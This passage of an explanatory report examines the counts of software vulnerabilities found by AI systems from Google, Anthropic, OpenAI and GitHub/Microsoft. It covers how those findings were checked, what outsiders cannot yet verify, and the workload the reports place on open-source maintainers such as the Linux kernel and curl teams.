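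*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes MDASH, a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which checking reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 reports. The companies sent these reports privately to six open-source projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than 5% of the findings became reports.

| Scan | Findings before checking | How they were checked | Findings left |
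|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep on V8 | 441 | Developers fixed the bug, and it was a vulnerability and not a duplicate | 45 |
| Anthropic's open-source scan | 37,966 | Outside firms reviewed 6,376 | 6,009 |
| OpenAI's Linux scan | 1,724 | The system exploited the flaw | 948 |
| GitHub and Microsoft's pilot | Thousands | The companies checked findings before reporting them | 99 |

Ranking the models by how many of their findings survived checking would be misleading. Big Sleep's 45 excludes real bugs that were not vulnerabilities, and most of Anthropic's candidates have not yet been reviewed. The low rate in the GitHub and Microsoft pilot could reflect a poor scanner, a strict filter or many duplicate reports. The number of findings before checking also depends on when a system records one. An agent that tests possible flaws and reports only those it confirms will look more accurate than one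 that reports every possible flaw, even if both find the same real ones.

### Claims that outsiders cannot yet check

Publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, so the companies hold back most of the evidence for their counts. Anthropic acknowledged that this limited what it could report about the abilities of Mythos Preview, the model behind many of its findings. In June 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the vulnerabilities had patches and that something about the data seemed wrong. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem" and rejected the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

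Anthropic's partial answer is a public ledger of hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and in practice nobody can write a different text that gives the same code. While a flaw is still secret, Anthropic publishes a hash of its details. When it later publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the details have not changed. The ledger had 7,349 entries in early November.

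The ledger prevents Anthropic from changing a finding afterwards or claiming someone else's discovery as an earlier one of its own. It does not show that a secret finding is correct. It covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, about one for every five candidates, so it reveals little about the rest.

Outside checks of the ledger have found problems. In June, Garrity counted only 27 fixed findings in it, although Anthropic's announcement referred to 88 published advisories. Ten undisclosed findings had also passed Anthropic's 90-day limit for publication, and Garrity found the policy's extensions and exceptions hard to follow. VulnCheck later identified 18 published findings that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The patches suggest that the bugs were real, but also that developers would have fixed them without Anthropic's help. VulnCheck expects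 such cases to become more common as unreported findings age and others discover the same flaws.

Secrecy also delays the evidence. By the time an outsider can examine a set of flaws in detail, the company may have replaced the model that found them, and newer models may have memorised the published details.

### Misses, effort and the choice of targets

Even perfect checking can only show that the reported flaws are real. The share of existing vulnerabilities that these scans find is unknown, and estimates of residual risk apply only to fuzzing. OpenAI reports that stronger models find more vulnerabilities in the kernel, which implies that weaker models miss real ones. There is no reason to think that the strongest model so far has found them all.

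Each way of checking also misses some kinds of bugs. Logic bugs rarely trigger automated checks, as Anthropic points out, so a count of verified crashes leaves out most of them. OpenAI's count of 948 excludes any kernel flaw that only leaks data or crashes the machine.

It is also often unclear how much effort went into a count. OpenAI published its model fees for the Linux run, but Anthropic's dashboard shows the number of findings and not the hours or dollars spent. A model that finds twice as many flaws as another may be better, or its developer may have run it for twice as long. Model fees also exclude the work people do in choosing what to scan, writing instructions and building tools for the agents.

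The results depend just as much on the choice of targets. The Linux kernel has about 40 million lines of code, so 948 vulnerabilities is about one for every 42,000 lines. A small library with the same density could yield only one or two. Big Sleep's researchers chose SQLite in 2024 because Team Atlanta had just found a bug there during the AI Cyber Challenge, which suggested there might be a more serious one. That was a sensible way to look for vulnerabilities, but the result is a poor guide to how Big Sleep would have done on a random program.

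Anthropic's new scanning service also selects its targets. According to *OSS Scanner*, it accepts established projects that are important for security, using criteria similar to those of OSS-Fuzz, and usually excludes new projects and copies of existing ones. Many of these projects have probably had years of fuzzing, so a scan of less popular software might find more flaws per project, though fewer people would benefit from the fixes.

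TechSpot reports that the vast majority of the kernel vulnerabilities with CVE entries are low priority or affect obsolete drivers and features that few people still use. An unweighted count of vulnerabilities found can therefore rise a lot without ordinary users becoming much safer.

### What maintainers receive

Open-source maintainers' experience with AI-generated bug reports has changed quickly. At first, most of these reports were a nuisance. The maintainer of curl complained about "slop" in July 2025 and stopped paying rewards for bug reports in early 2026 because fewer than 5% of the AI-generated submissions were valid, according to AI Beat's *Something happened a month ago, and the world switched* (2026).

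Anthropic says that maintainers have since gone from receiving mostly slop to receiving high-quality reports. It cites curl as evidence of the slop and a message on a Linux mailing list as evidence of the improvement. Willy Tarreau, a kernel maintainer, provides independent support for the improvement on Linux. InfoQ (2026) reported in April that he said most of the reports reaching the kernel's security list were now correct.

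Better models are probably only part of the explanation. AI Beat points out that curl paid for bugs, which gave people a reason to send as many reports as possible, whereas the kernel's security list pays nothing. People who report bugs there may have checked them first. The curl figure also covers submissions from anyone with access to a chatbot, while the large scans come from companies with their own security experts. The two groups could get very different results from the same model.

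Correct reports also create work. The Linux kernel's security list used to receive two or three reports a week, but by 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, wrote in May that the list had become "almost entirely unmanageable", TechSpot reports. The number of vulnerabilities found per kernel release rose from around 500 for version 6.9 to nearly 2,000 for version 7.2, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release*. The magazine stresses that the kernel has not become less secure. People are finding flaws that may be years old, and a limited number of developers have to fix them.

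A correct report takes a maintainer more work than a wrong one, because it needs a fix, a test and a release rather than just a rejection. An improvement in precision can therefore increase total work. Several companies have responded by limiting or preparing the reports they send. Anthropic aims to have people review reports first, to include suggested fixes where possible, and to send them at a pace maintainers can handle. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme with the security company Trail of Bits in which engineers review findings first and help with the patches. In April, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, was holding back several hundred unchecked kernel crashes from the maintainers.

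Models do some of the checking themselves. Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of the database Redis, said in a Hacker News comment quoted by InfoQ that language models often use a second stage to filter out bugs they cannot reproduce. This removes many false positives, but it can also discard real flaws that are hard to trigger. In the same discussion, a developer named Lynch, who had used Claude Opus 4.6 for similar work, put the share of false positives at below 20%. This is only one person's estimate, but it is far below curl's 95%.

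Maintainers can choose to check reports themselves by joining Anthropic's scanning service, which sends them the models' reports without waiting for human review. Anthropic recommends it only for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Many could not keep up, and some do not want such help. When Sheng and colleagues offered AI-written harnesses to 50 projects, more than half never replied.

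Maintainers can also reduce the load by removing code. In 2026, kernel developers deleted a batch of old drivers and the whole subsystem for ISDN, an obsolete type of digital phone line. The deleted code had contained dozens of recorded vulnerabilities.
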